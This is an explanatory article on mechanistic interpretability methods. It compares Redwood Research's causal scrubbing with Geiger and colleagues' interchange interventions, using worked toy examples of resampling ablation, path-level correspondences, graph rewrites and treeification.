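# How causal scrubbing matches a hypothesis to paths in a network, compared with node-based interchange interventions

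## Computational graphs and swapped activations

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions are two methods for testing a claim about how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. In both methods, the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it had on a different input, and compares the resulting output with what the claim predicts.

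Interchange interventions are the older method. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University used an early version in 2020 and developed its theory over the following years, most recently in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. Causal scrubbing comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022. The two methods differ in what they overwrite, and therefore in which wrong claims they fail to detect.

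### The network as a graph

A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes connected by edges. Each node computes a value, and the edges into it show which values it uses. The value a node produces on a particular input is its activation, which may be a single number or a vector with thousands of entries. A path is a chain of edges from the graph's input to its output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small example that will do here too. The network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each layer adds its result to whatever it received:

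A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ multiplies its input by ten. On the input 1, f₀ gives 2, A is 3, f₁ gives 30, and the output is 33. The input can take four paths to the output. It can bypass both layers, go through f₀ only, go through f₁ only, or go through f₀ and then f₁. These paths contribute 1, 2, 10 and 20, which add up to 33.

The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the network into nodes. A node can stand for a whole layer, one neuron, or anything in between, as long as the graph computes the same function as the network.

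Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and later language models, use the same kind of addition. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector called an embedding, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into logits, which are scores for every possible next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that every layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The running vector, which they call the residual stream, is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

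The heads inside one layer add up in the same way. The usual description stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the identical answer as a sum of separate contributions. So a head in the tenth layer takes in the embedding, plus the output of every head and every MLP in the nine layers below. The graph therefore needs an edge from each of those components to that head, and in general from every earlier component to every later one. (Real models also rescale the sum before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues set this aside, and it does not remove any edges.)

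The number of paths grows quickly under this arrangement. A model with two attention layers of eight heads each, and no MLPs, already has 9 × 9 = 81 paths, because at each layer a path either goes through one of the eight heads or skips them. GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads and one MLP each, has 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, and distinguishing positions in the text would increase the count further.

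Many of these edges may do very little. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128 of them. If one head writes its output in directions that a later head does not read, the graph still has an edge between them, but that edge carries nothing useful. Since an edge shows only that influence is possible, most of the work is finding out which edges the network uses for a given task.

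### What a circuit claim commits to

A circuit is a small part of the graph that a researcher thinks produces some behaviour. In a well-known example involving repeated text, GPT-2 is given the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" and assigns a high probability to "athan" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues explain this with two attention heads. The first, a previous-token head, records at the position of "athan" that the token before it was "N". The second, an induction head in a later layer, uses this information to attend from the final "N" to "athan", and raises that token's score.

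Proposing this explanation means claiming that these particular heads produce the behavior, that this particular information passes between them, and that whatever else the network computes is irrelevant to it.

Whether part of a network is irrelevant depends on the behaviour and the dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the dataset in the definition of a behaviour because a component can do quite different jobs on different kinds of text. For example, the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, accounts for how GPT-2 small completes certain artificial sentences. In one, Mary and John go to the shop and John gives a drink to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". The circuit may or may not have much to do with how the model handles names in a novel.

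Before causal scrubbing appeared in December 2022, researchers tested such claims mostly by ablation, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring how much the behaviour suffers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, replaced everything outside their circuit with average values and checked whether the behaviour survived. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early write-up of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, notes in a footnote that ablations are naturally suited to showing which components matter, but not what information each component processes. A circuit with the right heads could therefore pass Wang's test even if the explanation of what those heads compute were completely wrong.

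### The basic swap

Swapping an activation requires a base input, whose output the experimenter wants to preserve or compare, and a source input, which supplies the replacement. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the activation of one node, then runs it on the base input with the recorded value written over that node. The network recomputes everything downstream of that node as usual.

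Here is the swap in the toy network, with f₀ as the node, 1 as the base and 2 as the source:

| Node | Base run | Source run | Base run with f₀ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| f₁ | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Output | 33 | 66 | 55 |

The network outputs 55 when one node has its value from input 2 and the rest of the computation starts from input 1. Neither input produces 55 on its own. Papers that use causal inference notation, such as *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, would write this as the output on x given do(A = a(x′)), where x is the base input, x′ is the source input and A is the node whose value is swapped.

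How to interpret the 55 depends on the claim being tested. If f₀ were irrelevant, the output would have stayed at 33, so that claim is wrong. If the claim is that f₀ stores twice the input and that the network then adds the input and multiplies by eleven, the predicted output is 11 × (1 + 4) = 55, so the claim has passed a test. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the same swap in the interpretation and compares the two outputs, as in this second case. Causal scrubbing instead mostly picks source inputs on which, according to the claim, the activation means the same thing as on the base input, so the behaviour should stay the same.

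### Zero, mean or resampled

Redwood argued that the choice of replacement matters even for parts that are supposedly irrelevant, and this argument shaped the whole method.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, defines three common ways to replace an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input, drawn independently of the current one.

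Redwood Research takes "this part doesn't matter" to mean that the network may well rely on the activation looking the way it normally looks, but not on any connection between its value and the current input. This is weaker than claiming that the network makes no use of the activation at all, which would imply that one could replace it with an enormous number without effect. In practice that wrecks the model, and nobody who calls a component unimportant means to deny this. Resampling tests the weaker claim because, over many draws, the activation keeps its usual distribution but loses its link to the current input.

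If a node's activation is +3 on half of the dataset and −3 on the other half, and a second node squares it, the second node always outputs 9. Resampling the first node's activation doesn't change this output. But zero ablation and mean ablation both replace the activation with 0, the mean of +3 and −3, which the first node never produces. The second node then outputs 0, and the ablated network can fail for a reason unrelated to the claim.

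The error can also improve the model's score. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers whenever a certain module is set to its mean activation. The module is irrelevant on the data in question, but mean ablation makes it look useful if the model tends to guess too high on that data, and improves the score if the model tends to guess too low.

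The other example involves dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any one of them. A model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout disables M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose the hypothesis is that M2 is irrelevant, which is false, and that M2's mean activation is 0. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set M2 to 0, as dropout does, so the model switches to M3, performance barely drops, and the false hypothesis looks right. Resampling replaces M2's activation with an ordinary one from a different input. The model then doesn't switch to M3 and does significantly worse, which is correct evidence against the hypothesis.

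Redwood call this example "somewhat unrealistic", but later evidence makes it look more realistic. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the loss. For layers in the middle of the network, this compensation, together with late MLPs that suppressed the top answer less than usual, restored about 70% of the drop in the logits. Backup behaviour can therefore arise without dropout. This only partly helps Redwood's case, because McGrath and colleagues used resampling ablation, with replacement values from 15 other prompts, and the backup still activated. Resampling avoids the problem in the three-module example because M3 responds only when M2 outputs nothing, but real backup components may also respond when M2's counterpart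 produces ordinary-looking output from the wrong input.

Li and Janson raise a different objection. A resampled activation can "spoof" the model, so that it processes the present input as if it were another one. Part of the damage then comes from false information rather than the loss of what the component supplied. Li and Janson want to measure how well the model could have done without the component, so spoofing inflates their estimate of the component's importance. Redwood is instead testing the claim that the component's information about the input is irrelevant. If false information from the component changes the network's output, the network was using that information, and the claim is wrong. The objection still limits what one can infer from the size of the drop. A large drop under resampling shows that the component's link to the input matters, but it is a poor measure of how much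 the component was worth.

Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues found substantial variance between replacements, so a single swap is weak evidence and the experimenter has to average over a fair number of them.

### One node, several paths

In the toy network, f₀'s output goes both to f₁ and directly to the final sum. The swap in the table changed the value on both routes, but the experimenter could change it on just one. If only the direct route carries f₀'s value from the source, the network's output is 30 + 5 = 35. If only f₁ receives that value, the output is 50 + 3 = 53. Changing both gives 55, so one node and one pair of inputs can yield three different results.

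This matters when a hypothesis treats the two routes differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the possibility that f₀ and f₁ are both important but f₁ does not use what f₀ adds, which can happen when the two work in different dimensions of the residual stream. Swapping f₀ only in the input to f₁ tests this directly. Swapping f₀ everywhere cannot test it, because the output would change along the direct route whether or not the hypothesis is true.

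Large models raise the same issue. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies prompts that GPT-2 should complete with a year later than the one given. The MLP in layer 10 affects the logits both directly and through the MLP in layer 11. To measure how much layer 10's attention contributes through that layer's MLP, the researchers changed the attention output along both of these paths together and left its other paths to the logits unchanged. This technique, path patching, goes back to Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, which Redwood credits as a strong influence on causal scrubbing.

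A researcher who says that a node represents a quantity might be making a claim about the node or about each path through it. In the first case, the node has one value in any given run, shared by everything downstream. In the second, the value that goes to f₁ and the value that goes straight to the output may come from two different inputs, as long as the quantity is the same for both. Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions test the first claim, and causal scrubbing tests the second.

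## How a hypothesis is matched to part of the network

Causal scrubbing tests claims about paths, so the researcher must first specify which nodes and edges a claim is about. Redwood Research writes a hypothesis as three objects, (G, I, c). G is the network as a computational graph. I, the interpretation, is a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3. The correspondence c maps each node of I to a node of G.

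### The two graphs

A hypothesis has to explain the average of some function f over a dataset. Most often f is the network's loss, a number that is low when the network predicts well. Then each input includes its correct label, and f includes both the network and the loss calculation. f can also be another measurement, such as how closely a neuron in a vision model tracks the angle of a curve.

G must be extensionally equal to f, which means that the two give the same output on every input, however they compute it.

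In Redwood's running example, an input is three numbers and a true-or-false label, (z₁, z₂, z₃, y). Suppose nodes A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and D receives the outputs of A, B and C. The last node compares D's output with the label and outputs the loss. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, and D takes the OR of the two. Under this hypothesis, the third number and node C are irrelevant.

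| Node of G | What it reads in G | Counterpart in I | What the counterpart reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁, z₂, z₃ | A′: is z₁ > 3? | z₁ |
| B | z₁, z₂, z₃ | B′: is z₂ > 3? | z₂ |
| C | z₁, z₂, z₃ | none | nothing |
| D | A, B, C | D′: A′ or B′ | A′, B′ |
| Loss | D, y | Loss′ | D′, y |

The interpretation doesn't have to agree with the labels. D′ is True on the input (5, 0, 1). If the dataset labels that input False, the hypothesis implies that the network gets it wrong too.

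### Which matches count

Redwood requires c to be an injective graph homomorphism. Injective means that c never assigns the same node of G to two different nodes of I. A graph homomorphism preserves edges: because I has an edge from A′ to D′, G must have an edge from A to D. Each graph must also have a single input node and a single output node, and c must send input to input and output to output. (In the example, one input node supplies the whole of (z₁, z₂, z₃, y), and small nodes pick out its parts.)

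The important nodes of G are those in the image of c. Together with the edges that c carries over from I, they form a subgraph of G isomorphic to I, because c is injective and preserves edges.

This subgraph is also a union of complete paths from G's input to its output. I has no loops, so a walk backwards along the edges from any node must end at a node without incoming edges, and the input is the only such node. Likewise, a walk forwards must end at the output. Every node and edge of I therefore lies on a path from input to output, and c maps that path, edge by edge, to a path in G.

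The interpretation in the example has three paths. The first runs through z₁, A′ and D′, the second runs through z₂, B′ and D′, and the third runs from the label straight to the loss. G has ten paths, because each of the three numbers can reach D through A, B or C, and the label adds one more. The hypothesis is that the behaviour does not depend on what the other seven paths carry.

In causal scrubbing, a researcher can't test the statement "this head stores the subject's name" on its own. The hypothesis must also include a route that carries the name from the input to the head and a route from the head to the output, though both can be described coarsely.

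Edge preservation works in only one direction, so G may have edges between important nodes that I lacks. For example, z₂ and A are both important, but I has no edge from z₂ to A′. Under the hypothesis, the second number matters to B but not to A, which a list of important nodes could not express. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothesis about a small language model with induction heads, in which I has all the nodes of G and all but one of its edges. The missing edge runs from the first attention layer to the part of the induction heads that determines what information they copy. This hypothesis specifies only which paths matter, not what any node represents.

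### What the correspondence leaves out

The value of A′ is either True or False, while A's activation may be a vector of several hundred numbers. The correspondence pairs the two nodes but gives no rule for translating one value into the other. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know whether the network stores True as 1, as −6 or as a direction in activation space, but also can't inspect an activation to check that it has the right value.

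The test instead uses I to sort inputs into equivalence classes. Two inputs are equivalent for a node of I if that node has the same value on both. Here are Redwood's two sample inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), with two more added:

| Input | A′ | B′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | True | True | True |
| (8, 0, 4) | True | False | True |
| (1, 9, 2) | False | True | True |
| (2, 1, 6) | False | False | False |

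A′ has the same value on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without harming the behaviour. B′ has different values on these two inputs, so the hypothesis doesn't permit the same swap at B. At D, any of the first three inputs can supply the activation.

The activations within a class can differ. A could pass on the first number, 5 for one input and 8 for the other, and the swap would not change D's output if D only responds to whether that number exceeds 3.

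As Geiger and colleagues observe, causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose source inputs in this way. Two interpretations that sort the inputs into the same classes at every node therefore allow the same swaps and get the same result. For example, if A′ is redefined as "is z₁ at most 3?" and D′ as "not A′, or B′", all the classes stay the same, so the test cannot show whether A computes the original A′ or the redefined one. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) gives a case in which a network node computes 1/x₀ where the interpretation has x₀, and causal scrubbing accepts the match.

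The classes also depend on the dataset. The first numbers in the table are 5, 8, 1 and 2, so "greater than 4" and "greater than 3" sort the inputs into the same classes. Only an input with a first number above 3 and no higher than 4 could separate the two hypotheses. Redwood lists as a limitation that the method can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on the data, and that it has trouble whenever the correlation is strong.

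Features with many possible values cause a different difficulty, because causal scrubbing permits a swap only when the two inputs have exactly the same value in I. If A′ were the first number itself rather than a yes-or-no question about it, no two inputs in the table would be equivalent at A, so nothing could be swapped there. An input with a first number of 5.01 could not replace one with 5.02, even if the researcher expected the network to treat them almost identically. The same happens with very specific features of text. Redwood's example is a sequence with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such sequence, so there is nothing to swap it with.

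Coarse classes permit more swaps, which makes a hypothesis easier to refute. A hypothesis with very fine classes may pass the test only because the data allows few swaps.

### Redrawing the graph so that a match exists

Networks rarely have one node for each idea in the interpretation. But G only has to be extensionally equal to f, so the researcher can redraw G before matching the interpretation to it. Redwood Research describes several common ways to do this.

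The simplest change to the network's graph is to copy a node whose output different paths use in different ways. Suppose an attention head writes the identity of a name into the residual stream. One later head uses only the fact that the token is a name, and another uses which name it is. The interpretation then has two nodes, "is it a name?" and "which name is it?", but the mapping c from interpretation nodes to network nodes is injective, so it can't send both to the same head. The researcher therefore draws the head twice and connects each copy to one of the later heads. Both copies compute the same activation on the same input, so the network's output doesn't change. The test can now give the two later heads activations from different source texts. The first copy's activation may come from any text with a name in that position, while the second copy's must come from a text with the same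 name there.

Sometimes several components of the network compute one feature. The researcher can then either copy the feature's node in I, so that each component gets its own counterpart, or merge the components into one node of G. These two options test different hypotheses.

Suppose two heads both detect that the first number exceeds 3. When it does, one outputs 1 + z₃, the other outputs 1 − z₃, and the network adds them. The sum is 2 on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the researcher merges the heads, both outputs always come from the same source input, and the sum stays at 2. If the researcher copies the node in I instead, the outputs may come from different inputs. Taking the first from (5, 6, 7) and the second from (8, 0, 4) gives 8 + (−3) = 5. The separate version fails because the third number cancels only when it is the same for both heads, a dependence that the merged version does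 not test.

A third kind of rewrite lets researchers test the claim that only part of an activation matters. Researchers often think that a feature lies in a subspace, meaning certain directions of the activation vector, while the remaining directions hold unrelated information. To test this, the researcher splits the vector into its projection onto the subspace and a perpendicular remainder. For instance, if the activation is (3, 1) and the subspace is the diagonal direction in which both coordinates are equal, the projection is (2, 2) and the remainder is (1, −1). The researcher maps a node of I to the projection and leaves the remainder unmapped, so the test can replace the remainder with one from any other input. If another input has the activation (6, 2), its remainder is (2, −2), and adding this to the original projection gives (4, 0).

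The researcher may also have a formula φ for what a component computes. The component's output on an input x then equals φ(x) plus a residual, the part the formula misses. Suppose that φ(x) is twice the first number in the input, and that the component outputs 10.3 on (5, 6, 7) and 15.8 on (8, 0, 4). The formula gives 10 and 16, so the residuals are 0.3 and −0.2. Under the hypothesis, only the φ term carries important information. The test therefore keeps the 10 for the first input but may replace its residual with the second input's, which gives 9.8. If the formula is poor, the residuals are large and contain information the network uses, so swapping them noticeably harms its performance.

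This rewrite avoids the problem with exact equality. The formula's value can differ for every input in the dataset, which would leave nothing to swap if the component were a single node. After the split, the test can still swap the residual freely. Redwood considers resampling the residual more informative than setting it to zero, consistent with its general argument for resampling.

### One neuron, two features

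The split into an explained part and a residual also lets causal scrubbing handle superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons to represent several features at once. Chan and colleagues work through a model with one neuron and two features. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has to predict

y = a·x₁² + b·x₂²

with the formula

ỹ = (p·x₁ + q·x₂)² + e

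Here a and b are part of the task, e is a constant, and training adjusts the weights p and q to make the squared error small. The neuron receives only the sum p·x₁ + q·x₂, so it can't process the two features separately. Training can still give both weights nonzero values when a and b are similar and each feature is usually zero, because the features then rarely interfere with each other.

No node of the model corresponds to x₁ alone. But the square expands into separate terms:

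ỹ = p²·x₁² + q²·x₂² + 2pq·x₁·x₂ + e

The expanded formula is extensionally equal to the original, so the researcher may use it as G. The hypothesis maps one node of I to the x₁² term and another to the x₂² term. It maps no node to the product term, which is the interference between the features, so causal scrubbing takes that term's value from another, randomly chosen input.

With a, b, p and q all equal to 1 and e equal to 0, exchanging the interference between two inputs has this effect:

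| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct answer | Model's answer | Interference | Answer with the other input's interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The squared errors on the two inputs are 0 and 16 before the exchange and 16 and 0 afterwards, so the average is 8 both times. Chan and colleagues expect roughly the same loss in the general case. Under their assumptions the expected loss is exactly the same, because the features are independent and have mean 0, which makes the interference uncorrelated with the rest of the error.

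The hypothesis therefore explains the model's loss without explaining the interference. Chan and colleagues think this is the right result, since the model stores both features in one neuron and does not correct the resulting errors. If the model did compensate, for example by lowering its output on inputs where the interference is high, resampling would break the link between the compensation and the interference. The scrubbed loss would then differ from the original loss, and the researcher would have to add the compensation to the hypothesis.

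The same strategy applies to larger networks, where the researcher copies the neurons needed for each feature and puts the remaining error into a residual. But the explanation becomes as large as the network would be if every feature had its own neurons. The researcher also has to know the features already, because causal scrubbing only tests a proposed list of features.

### Giving every node a counterpart

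So far, nodes such as C have had no counterpart in I. The researcher can add one that has the same value on every input and that no other node of I uses. All inputs are then equivalent at this node, so the test may take C's activation from any of them, which is what it means for C to be unimportant.

The important nodes also have unimportant parents. A takes z₂ and z₃ as inputs, although under the hypothesis it depends on neither. B does depend on z₂, so the researcher makes separate copies of z₂ and z₃ for A and merges them into one node, which corresponds to a constant node in I. B gets a similar node for z₁ and z₃. The researcher also merges everything that leads into C, so that a single path connects C to the input. After these changes, G has six paths instead of ten, and the correspondence is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the nodes and edges of the two graphs.

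If A needs neither z₂ nor z₃, an informal hypothesis usually leaves open whether both should come from the same source input or may come from different ones. The merging settles this. Redwood considers both experiments reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses. Using separate sources permits more swaps, so it tests a more specific claim. By default, all the unimportant parents of one important node share a source.

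Redwood gives two reasons for not sampling every unimportant node separately. An attention layer can be drawn as one node or as one node per head, so the number of independent samples would depend on this arbitrary choice. Separate sampling would also destroy correlations that are normally present in the network's data, and some of these may matter.

### Other ways to write the correspondence

Some versions of causal scrubbing relax the edge rule and let an edge of I correspond to a longer path in G. A researcher can then claim that one head passes information to another without describing each step between them. This claim is vaguer, because G may contain several routes between the heads and the edge in I doesn't specify which one carries the information. Under the stricter rule, the researcher can merge the intermediate nodes into one of the two heads, which has a similar effect, or add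 the missing steps to I.

Geiger and colleagues reverse the direction of the map, using a function δ from the nodes of the network to the nodes of the interpretation. The function is partial, so some network nodes may have no counterpart, and surjective, so every node of the interpretation is the counterpart of at least one network node. A connection from one network node to another belongs to the circuit if the counterpart of the first is a parent of the counterpart of the second.

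In the running example, δ maps A to A′, B to B′ and D to D′, and leaves C out. Reversing any correspondence that satisfies Redwood's definition gives such a δ. But not every δ comes from such a correspondence, because δ can map two network nodes to the same node of I. For example, the two heads that jointly detect a first number above 3 could both map to A′, with no need to merge them or copy A′.

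*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) maps from the interpretation to the network, as Redwood does, but assigns each node a set of neurons, heads or other parts. This also lets several components share one role. In Redwood's version, the researcher must choose between merging and copying before the test, and the two-head example shows that this choice can change the result.

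### Does rewriting change the claim?

Chan and colleagues write that allowing these rewrites seems innocuous but is "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". In an extreme case, a researcher could replace the whole network with a lookup table that lists the output for every input. Similarly, if a network performs perfectly, so that its loss is always 0, the constant function 0 is extensionally equal to its loss. Either choice of G satisfies the definition, although neither keeps any of the network's mechanism. Redwood accepts this because causal scrubbing is meant to check a given interpretation, not to guarantee that it is mechanistic.

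Milder rewrites can also determine whether a hypothesis passes. In the earlier example, two heads output 1 + z₃ and 1 − z₃, and the hypothesis claims that neither uses the third number. If the heads are separate nodes, the test can give them different third numbers, which changes the sum, so the claim fails. If the researcher merges them into one node, the third number cancels inside it and the claim passes, even though both heads depend on that number. A critic can therefore object that once arbitrary rewrites are allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation and may only describe another graph that gives the same outputs.

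Defenders of rewriting reply that the network may have no original graph to be faithful to. Dividing an attention layer into a sum of separate heads is already a rewrite of the usual description. A graph can have one node per layer, one node per head, or separate nodes for subspaces of each head's output, and still describe the same computation. If nothing makes the head the correct unit, a hypothesis about two merged heads is as much about the network as one about each head separately.

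This is a good argument against banning rewrites, but not all rewrites are equally informative. When a researcher copies nodes, merges them or splits off a subspace, one can still read the value of every new node directly from the network's activations. When the researcher instead supplies a formula φ, the network may contain nothing that computes it separately.

The two-layer toy network always outputs 33 times its input, so a researcher may write its output as 40x − 7x and give each term a node. An interpretation with the same two terms then matches G perfectly. It also passes causal scrubbing, because it permits swaps only between inputs with the same x. Yet no layer of the network multiplies anything by 40. Passing supports a claim about the nodes of the rewritten graph, but the researcher needs a separate argument that those nodes correspond to something in the network.

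Rewriting also makes it difficult to combine hypotheses. Suppose two researchers have each proposed a hypothesis about the same behaviour, and the goal is a joint hypothesis that permits a swap only if both of the originals do. If their graphs have the same shape, each node of the joint interpretation can hold the pair of values from the matching nodes in the originals. But one researcher may have divided the network into heads while the other expanded it into features, and there may be no way to combine the two graphs. Redwood needs such combinations for a proposed check in which an adversary adds details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes. In December 2022, Redwood reported that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

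## Treeification and recursive resampling

In a hypothesis (G, I, c), the interpretation I determines which activations can replace which. Causal scrubbing makes these replacements separately on every path, and makes as many as possible in the same run. An ordinary computational graph doesn't allow separate replacements, because a node with two outgoing edges sends the same value along both. Redwood Research therefore explains the method on a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input.

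### One copy of the input per path

A small example network has four nodes. P holds the input, Q doubles it, R adds P and Q, and the output node S adds Q and R. On the input 1, Q is 2, R is 3 and S is 5. Three paths lead from the input to the output: P-Q-S, P-R-S and P-Q-R-S.

Let 1 be the base input, and let 10 and 100 be source inputs. Swapping activations at Q and R gives these results:

| Swap | Q | R | S | Inputs that reach S |
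|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Q from 10 | 20 | 21 | 41 | 1 and 10 |
| R from 100 | 2 | 300 | 302 | 1 and 100 |
| Q from 10, R from 100 | 20 | 300 | 320 | 10 and 100 |

In the last row, the base input does not affect the output, because everything P contributes to S passes through Q or R, and the swaps have overwritten both. Swaps of this kind never let more than two inputs reach S. If R is not swapped, it combines the base with whichever input supplied Q. If R is swapped, only its source input and the input that supplied Q reach S.

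Treeification removes this limit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it as a copying procedure: wherever several nodes use the output of one node, copy that node and everything upstream of it, so that each user has its own copy. Here Q feeds both R and S, so it needs two copies, and P then needs three. The order of copying makes no difference. In algebra, one writes out the formula in full and gives each occurrence of the input its own subscript:

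S(x) = 2x + (x + 2x)

S_T(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + (x₂ + 2x₃)

The tree has as many inputs as the graph has paths. When all the inputs are equal, the tree gives the same output as the original graph. With inputs 1, 10 and 100, it gives 2 + 10 + 200 = 212, a mixture of three inputs that none of the swaps in the table can produce. The toy network with layers f₀ and f₁ expands in the same way, to 10 × (2x₃ + x₂) + 2x₁ + x₀. If every input starts at 1, changing only x₃ to 2 gives 53, and changing only x₁ to 2 gives 35. These are the results found earlier by swapping f₀ on only one of its two routes.

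In a tree, replacing an activation is the same as replacing the copies of the input upstream of it, because those copies feed into nothing else. A list of inputs, one per path, therefore fully describes a scrubbed run.

An experimenter can also get 212 without drawing the tree. Running the network on 10, with Q's value taken from 100, gives R = 10 + 200 = 210. Running it on 1, with R replaced by 210, then gives 2 + 210 = 212. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention because the replacement value comes from a run that already contained a swap. They also describe causal scrubbing in terms of recursive interchange interventions.

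### The two permitted replacements

Under the hypothesis in Redwood's running example, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D takes the OR of the two results. This section uses "datum" for one entry of the dataset, an input together with its label, because "input" can also mean whatever feeds into a node.

An important activation may come from any datum on which the node's counterpart in I has the same value. In the tree, giving A its activation from (8, 0, 4) means putting (8, 0, 4) into every copy of the input upstream of A.

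An unimportant activation can come from any datum. This applies to C and also to single edges, because in the tree the experimenter can change the second number that A receives without changing the one that B receives.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing resamples activations both inside and outside the proposed circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues' ablation changed only those outside it.

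In the comments under Redwood Research's post, one of its authors later asked whether a simpler procedure would have been enough. The author guessed not, because giving a whole explanation a single score seems to require making every replacement at once. Testing replacements one at a time can miss errors, because if two components back each other up, replacing either one alone may not change the output even though replacing both does.

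### The recursion

The algorithm starts at the output of the interpretation and works back towards the input. At every node it draws new data for the node's parents, the nodes whose values it uses. A compact version of Redwood's pseudocode looks like this:

```
scrub(n, x):                  # n is a node of I, x is its datum
    g = c(n)
    if g is the input node:
        return x
    r = random datum          # for all unimportant parents of g
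    for each parent p of g:
        if p = c(m) for some parent m of n:
            x_m = random datum on which m has
                  the same value as on x
            value[p] = scrub(m, x_m)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p in an ordinary run on r
    return g computed from value
```

The experimenter estimates the scrubbed expectation by repeatedly drawing a random base datum and calling the function on the output node of I, then averaging the results. If the hypothesis is right, this average should be close to the network's ordinary average.

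The algorithm runs recursively without building the tree. If two nodes of I both use the value of m, it calls the function on m once for each node, and each call draws its own datum. The two calls correspond to two copies of m in the tree, but the computer only needs to keep track of the current chain of calls.

The recursion also stops at unimportant parents, whose activations come from an ordinary run on r. The number of calls therefore depends on the number of paths in the interpretation, which may be much smaller than the number in the network.

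### The OR example step by step

Let the base be (5, 6, 7) with the label True. The following table shows one possible set of draws from a larger dataset.

| Draw | Requirement | Datum | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | (5, 6, 7) | the label, True |
| For D | D′ is True, as on the base | (8, 0, 4) | nothing directly |
| For A | A′ is True, as on D's datum | (9, 2, 2) | z₁ = 9 |
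| For A's irrelevant inputs | none | (4, 5, 8) | z₂ = 5, z₃ = 8 |
| For B | B′ is False, as on D's datum | (2, 1, 6) | z₂ = 1 |
| For B's irrelevant inputs | none | (7, 7, 3) | z₁ = 7, z₃ = 3 |
| For C | none | (1, 9, 2) | all three numbers |

(Strictly, the function draws again at z₁, z₂ and the label, but it can only pick data with the same value there, so these draws change nothing.)

A now computes its activation from (9, 5, 8), B from (7, 1, 3) and C from (1, 9, 2). The last node compares D's output with the label of (5, 6, 7). The run uses seven different data points. Six supply values to the network, and the seventh, (8, 0, 4), only determines which data points may be sampled next. If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation still represents True and B's represents False, so D computes True and the loss should be similar to the original.

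On the base datum, B′ is True because 6 exceeds 3. After the draw for D, it must be False because the second number of (8, 0, 4) is 0. The hypothesis permits this change because it claims that only the OR affects the loss, and the OR is True either way. If the algorithm matched A and B to the base directly, B′ would always be True here. The run would then not test whether D passes on anything else that matters for the loss, such as whether both numbers exceed 3.

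More detailed interpretations involve more draws. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance combines up to 51 different inputs in one run. Under this hypothesis, one attention head reads every position of the sequence, and it accounts for 42 of those inputs.

### Which unimportant values share a datum

In the trace, both irrelevant numbers going into A come from the same datum, (4, 5, 8). B's come from another datum and C's from a third. This follows Redwood's default of one shared datum per node. Drawing separately for every unimportant parent can make the scrubbed network look either worse or better than it should.

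It looks worse when the real network relies on irrelevant terms cancelling, as the third number cancelled in the earlier two-head example. Separate draws prevent the cancellation, which alone may lower performance.

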